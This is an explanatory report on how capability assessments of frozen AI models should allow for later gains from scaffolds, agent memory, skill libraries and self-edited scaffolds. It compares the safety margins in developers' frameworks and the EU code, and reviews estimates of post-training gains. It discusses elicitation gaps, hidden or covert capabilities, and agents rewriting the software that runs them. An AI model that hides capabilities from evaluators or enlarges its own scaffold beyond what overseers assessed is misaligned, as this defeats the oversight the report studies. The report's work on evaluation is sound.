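# How much allowance capability assessments of frozen AI models should make for later gains from memory and self-improvement

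## What a capability assessment measures and what can change after it

A dangerous capability assessment is a set of tests to find out whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers run these assessments on their own models, usually before release, and so do government institutes and independent organisations. A developer can release a model with ordinary protections if the assessment places it well below a defined danger level, but has to add stronger protections or hold the model back if it is near or above that level.

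A capability assessment measures what a system can do when it is tested. The developer may freeze the model afterwards, which means that its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds) no longer change. The tools, instructions and stored notes around a frozen model can still improve, and the complete system may then manage tasks that it failed in the tests. So an assessor who wants to declare a model safely below the danger level has to leave some room for improvement. That room is the allowance, which developers' documents call a margin, a buffer or headroom.

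### From test tasks to a decision

Assessors start from a harm and work back to the capabilities that would enable it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines a capability threshold as the level at which access to a model would significantly add to someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. Thresholds are usually stated in words. A typical one, from a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that has since been replaced, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

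Nobody can ethically test that directly, so evaluators use stand-ins. A model might answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, or write longer answers for an expert to mark. Some evaluators have people attempt a difficult task with AI help to see how much the help adds. In other tests the model does practical work on a computer by itself, and these are the tests where the software around the model matters most.

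A language model alone only produces text. To make it act, testers wrap it in a scaffold, often called a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control loop that turn a model into an agent. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used a simple scaffold in its 2024 agent experiments. It let the model repeatedly choose between taking a reasoning step and using a tool, such as running a command on a computer.

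The example protocol that METR (2024) published alongside those experiments shows how runs become a score. Testers run the agent on each task several times, because results vary a good deal between identical runs, and average the outcomes. METR sorts the tasks into seven levels by the time a person needs, from questions of a minute or so up to jobs of 64 to 256 hours, such as writing a worm that turns a network into a botnet. Each level covers tasks four times as long as the level below. Adding the success rates of all the levels gives a number L, and the formula H = 4^L / 60 turns L into a time horizon in hours: roughly, how long a task the agent can manage, in human working time. An agent that solves everything at the bottom level, then 94, 80, 50 and 10 per cent at the next four, has L = 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. (Later time-horizon figures state a success rate, most often 50 per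 cent.)

In METR's protocol, the developer then adjusts the score for what might happen after the test, such as further training or some months of extra work on the agent, and compares the adjusted score with the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

### What testers miss and what comes later

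A poor score can mean a weak model or a weak test, so testers use elicitation to try to get a model to show the most it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists common techniques: prompting the model to break a task down, giving it access to a command line or the internet, having testers pick the best of several candidate answers, using an agent scaffold, and having groups of model instances criticise one another's work.

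METR (2024) also published guidelines on when to stop fixing an agent's failures. Some failures are spurious, such as when a bug in the agent's code cuts off the task instructions, or when the model refuses on ethical grounds that a little fine-tuning would remove. Under the guidelines, testers should fix these or count the run as a success. Other failures have no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Testers should try to solve these on practice tasks and accept any that remain in the real test. METR described the guidelines as informed guesswork not yet confirmed by experiment.

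Even careful testers usually get less from a model than someone else could, then or later. This difference is the elicitation gap, and it has two parts. The first is what the testers missed. A more skilled team could have reached a higher score at the time with the same model. The second is what becomes possible later, as people invent better scaffolds or the agent gathers experience. Better testing shrinks the first part but may do little about the second. METR's guidelines ask evaluators to sign a separate declaration for each part. In the first, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. In the second, they declare that their safety margin covers what more elicitation, scale and time would add.

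Testers have no access to some of what they miss. For example, a state might own a private database of software vulnerabilities that no evaluator has seen. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) allows for this by setting the threshold itself conservatively. Shah and colleagues also point out that there is always some way left to improve a model's result, and they treat the right amount of effort as an open question.

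It can be hard to tell whether testers missed a capability or it only became possible later. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes how Project Naptime, a scaffold for finding and exploiting software flaws, let an unchanged model exploit 71 per cent of a set of vulnerabilities on a single attempt and all of them over several attempts. Whether earlier testers missed this capability depends on whether they could have written such a scaffold themselves. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), there is also no reliable way yet to tell whether a scaffold reveals a capability the model already had or helps it learn a new one on the spot. The distinction makes no difference to someone defending a network, but it matters to the assessor, because more elicitation during the assessment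 might uncover a hidden capability but cannot uncover one that depends on the next year's experience.

### How an agent gains while its weights stay fixed

*EvoDS* (2026) lists the parts of an agent that researchers now improve without updating the model: prompts, memories, tools, skills and the agent framework itself. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, compare the frozen model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to his workshop. Better tools let him do more, but his dexterity stays the same. Three changes to the scaffold matter most for an allowance.

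Memory is text or data that an agent stores from earlier tasks and reads in later ones. For example, suppose an agent that classifies messages for a security team misjudges one. A person corrects it, and the agent stores the reason as a short lesson. When a similar message arrives a week later, the software finds the lesson and puts it in the prompt. *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis* (2026) considers a memory to be working if a lesson from one message improves the result on a similar message that was not available when the agent wrote the lesson.

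A skill library holds reusable instructions or programs. *MemSkill* (2026) cites SkillWeaver, a system in which agents discover and refine skills for using websites. Such an agent might learn by trial and error how to search a particular booking site, save the steps that worked, and reuse them later. *Evo-Harness* (2026) distinguishes skills from memory because a memory stores information, while a skill encodes how to do something.

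With a self-edited scaffold, the agent rewrites the software that runs it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that writes a script for isolating tests and reuses it in later rounds. The agent can now check repairs that it could not check before, though the model has not changed. This is a thought experiment, and they propose a test of their hypothesis but do not run it. The example also shows how little separates a saved skill from an edited scaffold, since a script that the agent calls occasionally is a skill but becomes part of the scaffold once every later task passes through it.

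Fine-tuning, by contrast, continues the training and changes the weights. *ENGRAM* (2026) describes a method that moves an agent's stored experience into the weights, compares the retrained model with the original plus its memory, and then removes the memory. The resulting model is no longer the one that the assessors tested. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that an auditor who only checks whether the weights changed will catch retraining but miss a rewritten scaffold. They also say that current safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training events. That is a little too broad, because Anthropic's 2025 policy also called for a new comprehensive assessment once six months of elicitation improvements, including scaffolding, had accumulated.

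Spending more compute on the same attempt is a third way to improve results. Testers can allow longer reasoning or more tries, or have the model propose eight actions at every step and a second model choose among them, as METR did with its strongest agent of 2024. This searches more thoroughly within what the model and scaffold already allow, but nothing carries over to the next task. Testers can buy this compute during the assessment, but they cannot buy the notes an agent would accumulate over a year. METR's protocol sets a minimum budget of twice what human labour on the task would cost.

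A test's design determines whether it can detect accumulated gains. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tests systems under two conditions. In one, it builds a fresh system at every stage, with nothing carried over. In the other, the system keeps a state that it updates from stage to stage. An assessment that uses only fresh systems measures an agent with no experience, so it misses any gains from what the agent stores over months of use.

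### The condition that an allowance has to meet

Write S for the score in the assessment, T for the threshold on the same scale, and G for the gain that someone can be expected to add before the next assessment. METR's procedure of adjusting the score and then comparing it amounts to asking that S + G should not exceed T. Put in terms of the allowance:

G ≤ T − S

G should include both parts of the elicitation gap, because an outsider who obtains the model benefits from what the testers missed and from any methods invented since.

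Suppose a developer tests a frozen model on 100 hacking tasks and the agent solves 40. The developer's security staff judge that 60 would mark the threshold, which leaves an allowance of 20. They think a stronger team could have got 45 from the model on the same day, and they expect memory and saved skills to add another 10 in the six months before the next assessment. G is therefore 15, the agent should end the period at 55, and the condition holds with 5 tasks to spare. If the developer lets customers share their agents' skill libraries and the later gain turns out to be 18, G becomes 23 and the agent reaches 63, which is above the threshold even though the weights have not changed.

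The time between assessments matters as much as the size of the improvements. If the developer in the example had kept the original gain of 10 per half-year but assessed only once a year, G would have been 25 and the condition would have failed. A framework's re-assessment trigger, the event or time limit that requires a new assessment, therefore determines how much G has to cover.

The measured score S and the threshold T are uncertain too. METR advises a developer who wants to be 95 per cent confident of staying below a threshold to keep testing until the whole confidence interval lies below it, or else to treat the model as above it. T rests on judgement, since someone has to decide how many solved tasks correspond to a written threshold about weapons. A deliberately low T already includes some allowance for later gains, and an assessor who relies on it should say so. Otherwise a reader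 cannot tell whether the margin has been counted once, twice or not at all. The estimate of the later gain, G, can be checked afterwards. METR suggests having another team try to beat the score, and comparing the agent's later performance with the projection.

Gains are hard to measure accurately even when a model's weights are frozen. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports ten rounds of scaffold changes around Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, that seemed to raise its score from 0.330 to 0.386. Those runs took place on different days and machines. When the researchers tested the old and new scaffolds on one machine in one night, the gain shrank to 0.019 on the development tasks and 0.012 on held-out ones, within the noise.

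### Why the published units do not line up

The subtraction T − S only makes sense if all three quantities are on the same scale, but published gains are reported on at least four scales: percentage points, relative per cent, multiples of training compute, and calendar months.

The same improvement can look different in percentage points and in relative terms. In METR's 2024 experiments, OpenAI's own post-training of GPT-4 raised the success rate on a set of agent tasks from 5 to 30 per cent, a gain of about 25 points and a sixfold increase. Post-training is the work done on a model after its main training run. METR's additions to the agent then raised the rate from 30 to 38 per cent, a gain of about 8 points, or 27 per cent, that was not statistically significant. A model with a different starting score may not gain the same amount by either measure. A model already at 30 per cent, for example,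 cannot improve sixfold on a scale that ends at 100. The gain in points also depends on the choice of tasks. METR chose tasks partly because its agents were likely to succeed at some and fail at others, and it warned that this may exaggerate the differences. Much harder tasks might have shown no gain.

Some gains are expressed as multiples of training compute. Anthropic's 2025 policy defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement, including from better algorithms, equal to what K times the training compute would have brought. UK AISI similarly estimates that the gains from elicitation techniques are comparable to those from five to twenty times more training compute. Shah and colleagues cite an improvement of up to twenty times on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of hacking skills, after researchers gave a model tools and let it reason step by step. That figure isn't comparable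 to UK AISI's because it multiplies the benchmark score rather than the training compute. Converting a compute multiple into points requires knowing how scores on the tasks in question rise with compute, and they may rise steeply for programming and hardly at all for something else.

Calendar time doesn't measure how much people have improved an agent, since a hobbyist and a large company will not make equal progress in six months. Anthropic counted elicitation work in calendar time because, according to its policy, it had no metric that would estimate the work's effect more precisely.

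Even a single scale can mislead if gains compound. Suppose an agent has a time horizon of 2 hours and the threshold is 8 hours, which leaves an allowance of 6 hours. A change that doubles the horizon to 4 hours seems to use a third of that allowance, but a second doubling would use all the rest. Measured in doublings, the allowance was two, and the first change used half of it.

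## The allowances written into developers' frameworks and regulation

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which sets out the capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model has them. The early versions called for new tests after a set multiple of training compute, and Anthropic also specified the size of the buffer it wanted below the threshold. Later versions dropped most of these numbers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin but leaves its size to the developer. These documents set a duty to consider later gains but give very little guidance on how much to allow for them.

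Anthropic's documents show most clearly how this came about, because the company published its numbers, later admitted where it had missed them, and then explained why it dropped them.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), adopted that September, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic classed its models at the time as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever the protections for the next level were not ready.

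A model in training can cross a danger level between two tests, so Anthropic set both a testing interval and a safety buffer. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, during a training run if necessary, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. It intended the tests to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the danger level. The buffer was larger than the interval so that training could continue during evaluations.

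A hypothetical example shows how much room this left for later gains. Suppose danger begins at 600 units of effective compute and the tests trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 does not trigger them, so its developer can keep training to 395 before the next compute-based test is due. By then only a factor of 1.5 separates the model from danger. If the developer had frozen the model at 99, the full sixfold buffer would remain. The room for better scaffolds therefore depended on where training stopped, at least until the next quarterly test. UK AISI estimates that elicitation techniques are equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, a range that is well above 1.5 and mostly above 6.

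Anthropic also had to turn the buffer into a test score. For autonomy, it listed five example tasks that would each take an expert roughly two to eight hours, such as writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines. The model gets ten tries at each task and passes if it succeeds once, because Anthropic expected that a model which succeeds one time in ten could easily be improved. The warning is triggered when the model passes half the tasks. Anthropic chose this threshold to implement the buffer, but gave no calculation linking it to a sixfold difference in compute.

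The ten tries are also an allowance, in a different unit. If the tries are independent, a model with a true success rate of 10 per cent on a task passes it about 65 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 5 per cent passes about 40 per cent of the time. The rule therefore allows for a better scaffold that turns a rare success into a reliable one. It makes no allowance for tasks that the model never solves, though an agent with a year of notes might solve some of them.

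From the start, Anthropic defined an ASL-3 model as one that already had the dangerous capability, or would have it after extra post-training work costing less than 1 per cent of what the training run cost. That work included fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use and prompt engineering, using the best techniques the company knew of at the time. The definition did not cover techniques that had yet to be invented. Anthropic acknowledged this problem when discussing theft, saying that a stolen ASL-3 model might, with small probability, survive and spread after new post-training improvements, whose size was hard to estimate. For higher levels it suggested testing at every doubling of effective compute, or a more conservative buffer to keep up with progress in elicitation.

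The 1 per cent limit works well for fine-tuning, whose cost can be compared with the cost of training. It works less well for memory, because an agent accumulates notes during ordinary work that customers already pay for, so estimates of the cost of improving the model may omit the cost of acquiring them.

The policy also covered the case in which the allowance failed. If it turned out that testers had not brought out the full capabilities of a model already on sale, and that it could in fact pass the ASL-3 tests, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and check whether any existing uses posed an emergency. Anthropic expected the buffer to make withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

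### The admitted shortfalls and the move to six months

Anthropic replaced this policy in October 2024 and reviewed how well it had kept to the old one. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls. It finished its latest round of tests three days late. It replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without amending the policy, although an ambiguous passage might have required an amendment. Some of its tests lacked basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The tests in one unnamed domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

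Anthropic said its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were rising fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary.

The missing elicitation probably matters more for an allowance than the three days. Step-by-step prompting is among the easiest improvements for an outsider to make, and a buffer that has to cover it leaves less room for new improvements. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low, but nobody outside the company appears to have checked that judgement at the time.

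The new policy kept the fourfold compute trigger, lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six, and removed the sixfold buffer. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that testing every three months had pushed teams to evaluate often rather than thoroughly. It adds that specific methods could go out of date as research moved on, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer with confidence. Anthropic also stopped requiring testers to spend 1 per cent of compute on elicitation. Instead, they had to match the effort expected of an adversary and estimate informally how further work would change the results.

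The change doubled the time over which the gains G could build up and left no figure for the margin T − S that they had to stay within.

Version 2.2, from May 2025, applied the triggers to existing models as well as new ones, so the six-month rule also covered frozen models. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, could also order an assessment earlier. This approach suits scaffold gains better than a rule tied to training alone. Its weakness, which Anthropic acknowledged in the policy, is that a six-month interval measures time rather than progress.

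In the assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". So the allowance was supposed to cover every unsurprising advance. A footnote defined "widely accessible" techniques as those available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. Anthropic included headroom because, in the months after testing, someone might steal the model or modify it through the company's fine-tuning products. It added that these effects were very difficult to estimate given the state of research.

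The definition excludes what a state or a large rival might do with private tools. It seems to include memory, since a store of notes needs little more than a text file and a way to search it. It is less clear whether it covers scaffolds that the model edits itself. A moderately resourced group may lack the engineers to build an elaborate scaffold, but it doesn't need them if the model can write one. What counts as widely accessible therefore depends partly on the capability being tested.

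"Surprising" also needs a reference point, and the informal forecasts came closest to providing one. Anthropic committed to estimating how far widely available elicitation techniques might improve, and how the model would do on the same tasks when the next round of testing began. Together those estimates are a forecast of S + G. Outsiders could have checked them against the next round of tests if Anthropic had published them as numbers, but the policy required only informal estimates.

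### Version 3 and the end of the fixed triggers

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. In version 3.4, in force from July 2026, the fourfold and six-month triggers appear only in the changelog's description of the 2024 changes. The body of the policy sets no margin between a measured capability and a threshold, and does not mention scaffolds or agent memory.

In the post announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. In some cases a model had clearly approached a threshold, but nobody could be certain whether it had crossed it. In biology, the main example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models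 were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic's other reasons for the rewrite were that governments had moved slowly and that it doubted one company could put the strictest protections in place alone.

Risk Reports have replaced the triggers. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already covered. Between reports, it publishes an analysis of a single model when it releases one that is significantly more capable than any it has analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The policy does not define "significantly" by a multiple of compute or a test score.

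Every report covers all released models, so a frozen model does get reviewed, but the review can be slow to catch a change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had each report cover the models on release when it was published. Version 3.4 allows a coverage date up to 30 days earlier. If reports come six months apart, a scaffold invented the day after a coverage date may not have to appear in a published report for about seven months. The single-model analyses offer little help because they depend on releasing or identifying a more capable model, and a much better scaffold around an old model would not clearly trigger one.

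The threshold for automated research has also moved away from anything a test can measure. In version 3.0, Anthropic's working definition was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or that AI progress has doubled its pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. For example, if a normal year of progress amounts to a ninefold increase in effective compute, a doubled pace means an increase of about 81-fold. That is the pace of a whole field, so an assessor cannot compare it with an agent's test score to find how much margin remains.

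The wording also shifts the burden of proof. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below. Doubt about later gains therefore counted towards stronger protections, so the default acted as an unquantified allowance. Under version 3.4, the automated research threshold, which concerns self-improvement most directly, counts as met when Anthropic concludes that it is. An unresolved case therefore leaves it unmet, and precaution is no longer the default. Anthropic says it took the precautionary course in past ambiguous cases, and it keeps its ASL-3 protections in place.

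### What the assessments rest on now

The test scores on which any allowance depends have also become less useful. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of automated research for Claude Opus 4.6. The model scored so near the top of most of the autonomy tests that they could no longer separate a capable model from a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to conclude that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher.

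METR's review also mentions the prospect of a model becoming a drop-in entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to scaffolding or tooling. This is an allowance for scaffold gains, and it is more specific than anything in the body of the current policy, although it is stated in months and depends on how people interpret "modest". But 16 employees' estimates of the effect of tools that do not exist yet are weak evidence for such an important threshold, and there is no way to tell from them how wrong they might be.

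Anthropic has been fairly open about this weakness. In February 2026 it wrote that confidently ruling out the entry-level researcher threshold was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic (2025) had already said in a pilot report on sabotage that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the capabilities concerned.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists four limitations of its case on misaligned models. Two concern capability: models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. The headings of the four limitations do not mention gains that a model makes at a fixed scale, through memory or a better scaffold. According to ai.rud.is' blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated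 research as low, but with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The company took this step in November 2026, outside its framework. Such a pause limits the release of new weights, but customers can still improve the agents they have built around models already on sale.

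### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Version 2, from April 2025, has no such multiple. It instead treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. Testers are supposed to use the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI commits to accounting for the remaining uncertainty, watching for new techniques and reassessing its evaluations as needed.

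Calling the score a lower bound is correct, and it is a useful warning against treating a test result as the most a model can do. But it doesn't provide an allowance. Testers who know only that a model can solve at least 40 tasks out of 100 cannot conclude that it will stay below 60. They need an upper estimate of the gain, and the framework gives no method for producing one.

OpenAI's triggers for a new assessment extend beyond training. The 2025 version covers agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier, including significant agents that the company uses only internally. It also covers important changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if they make the earlier report no longer reasonably applicable. A new OpenAI agent built on an old model could require a new assessment. A customer's agent that gradually builds up a skill library would not meet these triggers, because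 OpenAI has not deployed anything new.

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The tests were to leave an adequate safety buffer for the gap between rounds. The company did not put a number on "adequate", but Anthropic's reasoning from 2023 implies that the buffer for tests this far apart has to be larger than sixfold, or a model could go from safe to dangerous between two tests.

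Google DeepMind had dropped both intervals by February 2025. It now used an alert threshold, a test result signalling that a model may reach a critical capability before the next round of tests. The company wanted testers to give the model suitable scaffolding so that they would also assess the systems people were likely to build with it. It could test more often or move the alert threshold if the rate of progress suggested that the buffer was no longer adequate.

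An alert threshold is the capability threshold minus an allowance, so the company has to estimate later gains to set one, whether or not it publishes the estimate. An advantage over a fixed buffer is that the alert threshold can be moved. If agents began to gain twice as much from memory between two rounds, the company would have to set an earlier alert under the rule, whereas a sixfold buffer would stay at six. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework again, to version 3.1 in April 2026, so the 2025 wording may no longer apply.

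### The European code and METR's protocol

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most capable models a way to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Under its chapter on safety and security, signatories should decide in advance which levels of risk they will accept, and include a safety margin when they apply those limits.

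The margin must be appropriate to the risk and account for sources of uncertainty such as capability improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation in the tests and ineffective safeguards. The first two make up the elicitation gap, so the code formally requires the margin to cover all of G. But the code gives no figure, unit or method of calculation, so a developer could comply with a large margin or a very small one, depending on what the regulator accepts as appropriate.

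Its rules on elicitation are more concrete. Testers must adapt the scaffolding, tools, test-time compute and fine-tuning to match what realistic misusers could do. They must also test the model in the way people are expected to use it, for example with equivalent tools.

The code also requires signatories to update their report on a model when they have reason to believe that a material change has undermined the case for its safety. Examples include further post-training, access to additional tools and more compute during use. Developers must update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model's capabilities and tools have not changed. These rules come close to covering a frozen model when the agent built on it improves. But they depend on the developer noticing the improvement, and much of what an agent learns at a customer's site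 may be invisible to the developer.

METR's 2024 example protocol is not binding, but it comes closest to the calculation an allowance needs, because the developer adds the projected gains to the measured score and so keeps the margin on the same scale. METR's example agent has L = 3.34 and a time horizon of 1.7 hours. If a developer set the threshold at 8 hours, the horizon could grow almost fivefold before the agent reached it, a gain of about 1.1 in L. The developer would have to argue that no combination of training, elicitation and time will add that much before the next test.

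It is sensible to make the developer supply the evidence, but this only works if someone has measured how much scaffolds and months of work usually add, as METR has in its agent experiments.

### Whether a framework should contain a number

The best evidence for numerical buffers is Anthropic's own list of shortfalls. The company could admit that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish a sixfold buffer only because it had put that figure in writing. If the policy had required only an adequate buffer, the same tests might well have passed without comment. A number also commits a company before it knows the results. Under a standard such as "sufficiently far below", managers with a valuable model ready could decide that a small measured gap is enough.

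In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises other people had relied on, which made future trust between laboratories and governments harder to build. He credits the company with saying openly that it would not keep them. In a companion post, he reads the new policy as a plan of action whose central principle is trust, since it rests on strong arguments and Anthropic can change the text whenever it likes. His complaint is much broader than margins, but it applies to them too. A reader of version 3.4 who wants to know how much scaffold improvement Anthropic has allowed for has to trust that the company considered the question.

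Anthropic's case against the old numbers is serious, though. Nobody had derived the sixfold figure from data on post-training gains. It was mainly meant to stop training from overshooting between tests, a problem that frozen models don't pose. The company could not measure whether it had achieved the buffer, and short deadlines made the tests worse. A wrong number can also do harm by looking authoritative, because a developer who has kept the prescribed distance may stop looking for reasons to keep a larger one. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the 2026 changes inside Anthropic, considers the whole strategy of specific commitments an error and prefers aspirational goals, by thezvi's account.

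These objections count more against that particular buffer than against stating any buffer. If evaluators cannot say how much a model will gain, they also have a weak basis for saying that it is far enough below the threshold, and omitting the number does not strengthen that basis. Uncertainty about gains is normally a reason for a larger margin. The objection about false authority is harder to answer, but it would carry less weight if developers published a new estimate of later gains with each assessment, stated the period it covers, and reported at the next assessment how much the agent had actually improved. Version 2's informal forecasts already took this form and lacked only figures and publication.

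This would not help where tests have saturated. If a model already scores near the top, the test leaves no room to measure a margin, and the developer needs harder tasks before any margin, numerical or not, means much.

### The written allowances compared

| Body and document | Allowance for later gains | Unit | What triggers a new assessment | Whether scaffold changes count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
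| Anthropic, version 1, 2023 | Sixfold buffer, mainly against overshoot in training | Effective compute | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Yes, if known at the time and cheap; tools named in the quarterly trigger |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, 2025 | Headroom for unsurprising advances in widely accessible techniques | None for the headroom | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of elicitation improvements | Yes, agent scaffolding named |
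| Anthropic, version 3.4, 2026 | None stated | None | Risk Report every three to six months; extra analysis for significantly more capable or riskier models | Not mentioned in the body |
| OpenAI, version 2, 2025 | Test result treated as a lower bound | None | New frontier models, major agentic systems, significant changes in deployment | Yes, for OpenAI's own systems |
| Google DeepMind, first version, 2024 | Adequate buffer, size not given | None for the buffer | Every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Interval refers to fine-tuning |
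| Google DeepMind, February 2025 version | Alert threshold set below the critical level | Test results | Periodic tests, more frequent if progress speeds up | Testers add suitable scaffolding |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Appropriate margin covering later improvements and under-elicitation | None | Material changes; every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Yes, if material; additional tools named |
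| METR, example protocol, 2024 | Projected gains added to the score | Time horizon | End of the period that the projection covers | Yes, as months of extra work on the agent |

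## Estimates and forecasts of gains after training

When Anthropic chose its sixfold buffer in September 2023, many papers had reported techniques that raised a model's benchmark score, but those gains were hard to compare with a sixfold increase in training compute.

Three months later, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit for these gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed 16 techniques from published papers and ran no experiments of their own. Where the data allowed, they estimated what multiple of the original training compute would have produced the same improvement, and they called this multiple the compute-equivalent gain. If a scaffold makes a model as good as one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

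They sorted the techniques into five kinds:

- Tool enhancements teach a model to use something like a web browser or a calculator.
- Prompting enhancements change the text the model receives, for instance by adding a few solved examples.
- Scaffolding enhancements are programs that organise the model's work and pass information between copies of it.
- Solution-choice enhancements generate many answers and pick one.
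- Data enhancements produce better material for fine-tuning.

Only some of these gains apply to a frozen model. The prompting and scaffolding techniques don't change the weights, but most of the others require fine-tuning either the model itself or a helper model that rates its answers.

### From a benchmark score to a compute multiple

A model trained with compute C scores p without the enhancement and p* with it. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated training compute that an unenhanced model would need to reach p*.

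One of Davidson and colleagues' cases concerns a verifier, a second model that rates candidate answers to maths problems so that the system can submit the best one. Earlier verifiers were trained only on whether the final answer was right. Researchers at OpenAI instead trained one on human judgements of every step of the reasoning, which raised the score by about 8 percentage points. Davidson and colleagues converted this gain into an equivalent increase in training compute by comparing two models that used the old kind of verifier. The smaller model scored 52 per cent, and the larger one, trained with roughly 200 times the compute, scored 72 per cent. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, a gain of 8 points is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8 times, the compute.

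The papers often reported too few results to draw such a line, so Davidson and colleagues gave a lower bound instead. For example, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a verifier beat the 175-billion-parameter version without one on a set of maths word problems. Training the larger model took about 26 times as much compute, so the verifier's gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

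### The headline figure and the weakest estimates

The most quoted result comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that took part in the study. It reports that some enhancements match training with 5 to 20 times more compute, at less than 1 per cent of the cost. It also gives a typical range of 5 to 30 times on relevant benchmarks. UK AISI's range for elicitation techniques is also 5 to 20, so the two figures may not be independent evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the finding as a roughly fivefold gain, although Davidson and colleagues found that most of the gains were larger.

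The 1 per cent covers only the one-time compute for fine-tuning. It leaves out labour, such as the 800,000 human judgements needed for the step-by-step verifier, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each. It also leaves out the cost of running the enhanced system. Rating 100 candidate answers made each question about 200 times as expensive. That would be prohibitive for a company with millions of users, but someone who needs one working exploit might be willing to pay it.

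Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate, though they think the estimates are informative taken together. Several are very shaky:

- Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, had a gain of about 9 or more on several tests with Google's PaLM models. The largest PaLM was undertrained for its size, which makes extra compute look less useful and the prompt look better. With another company's models the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests. On an eighth it came out at 0.05, because the larger model had scored worse than the smaller one.
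- Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text gave a gain of 1,700 on a hard maths benchmark. Adding a majority vote over many answers gave 1.2 million. The researchers themselves thought some of these figures implausible.
- InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, had a gain above 3,900 in how often people preferred its answers. Its developers had optimised it for exactly that, and it gained nothing on many ordinary language tests.

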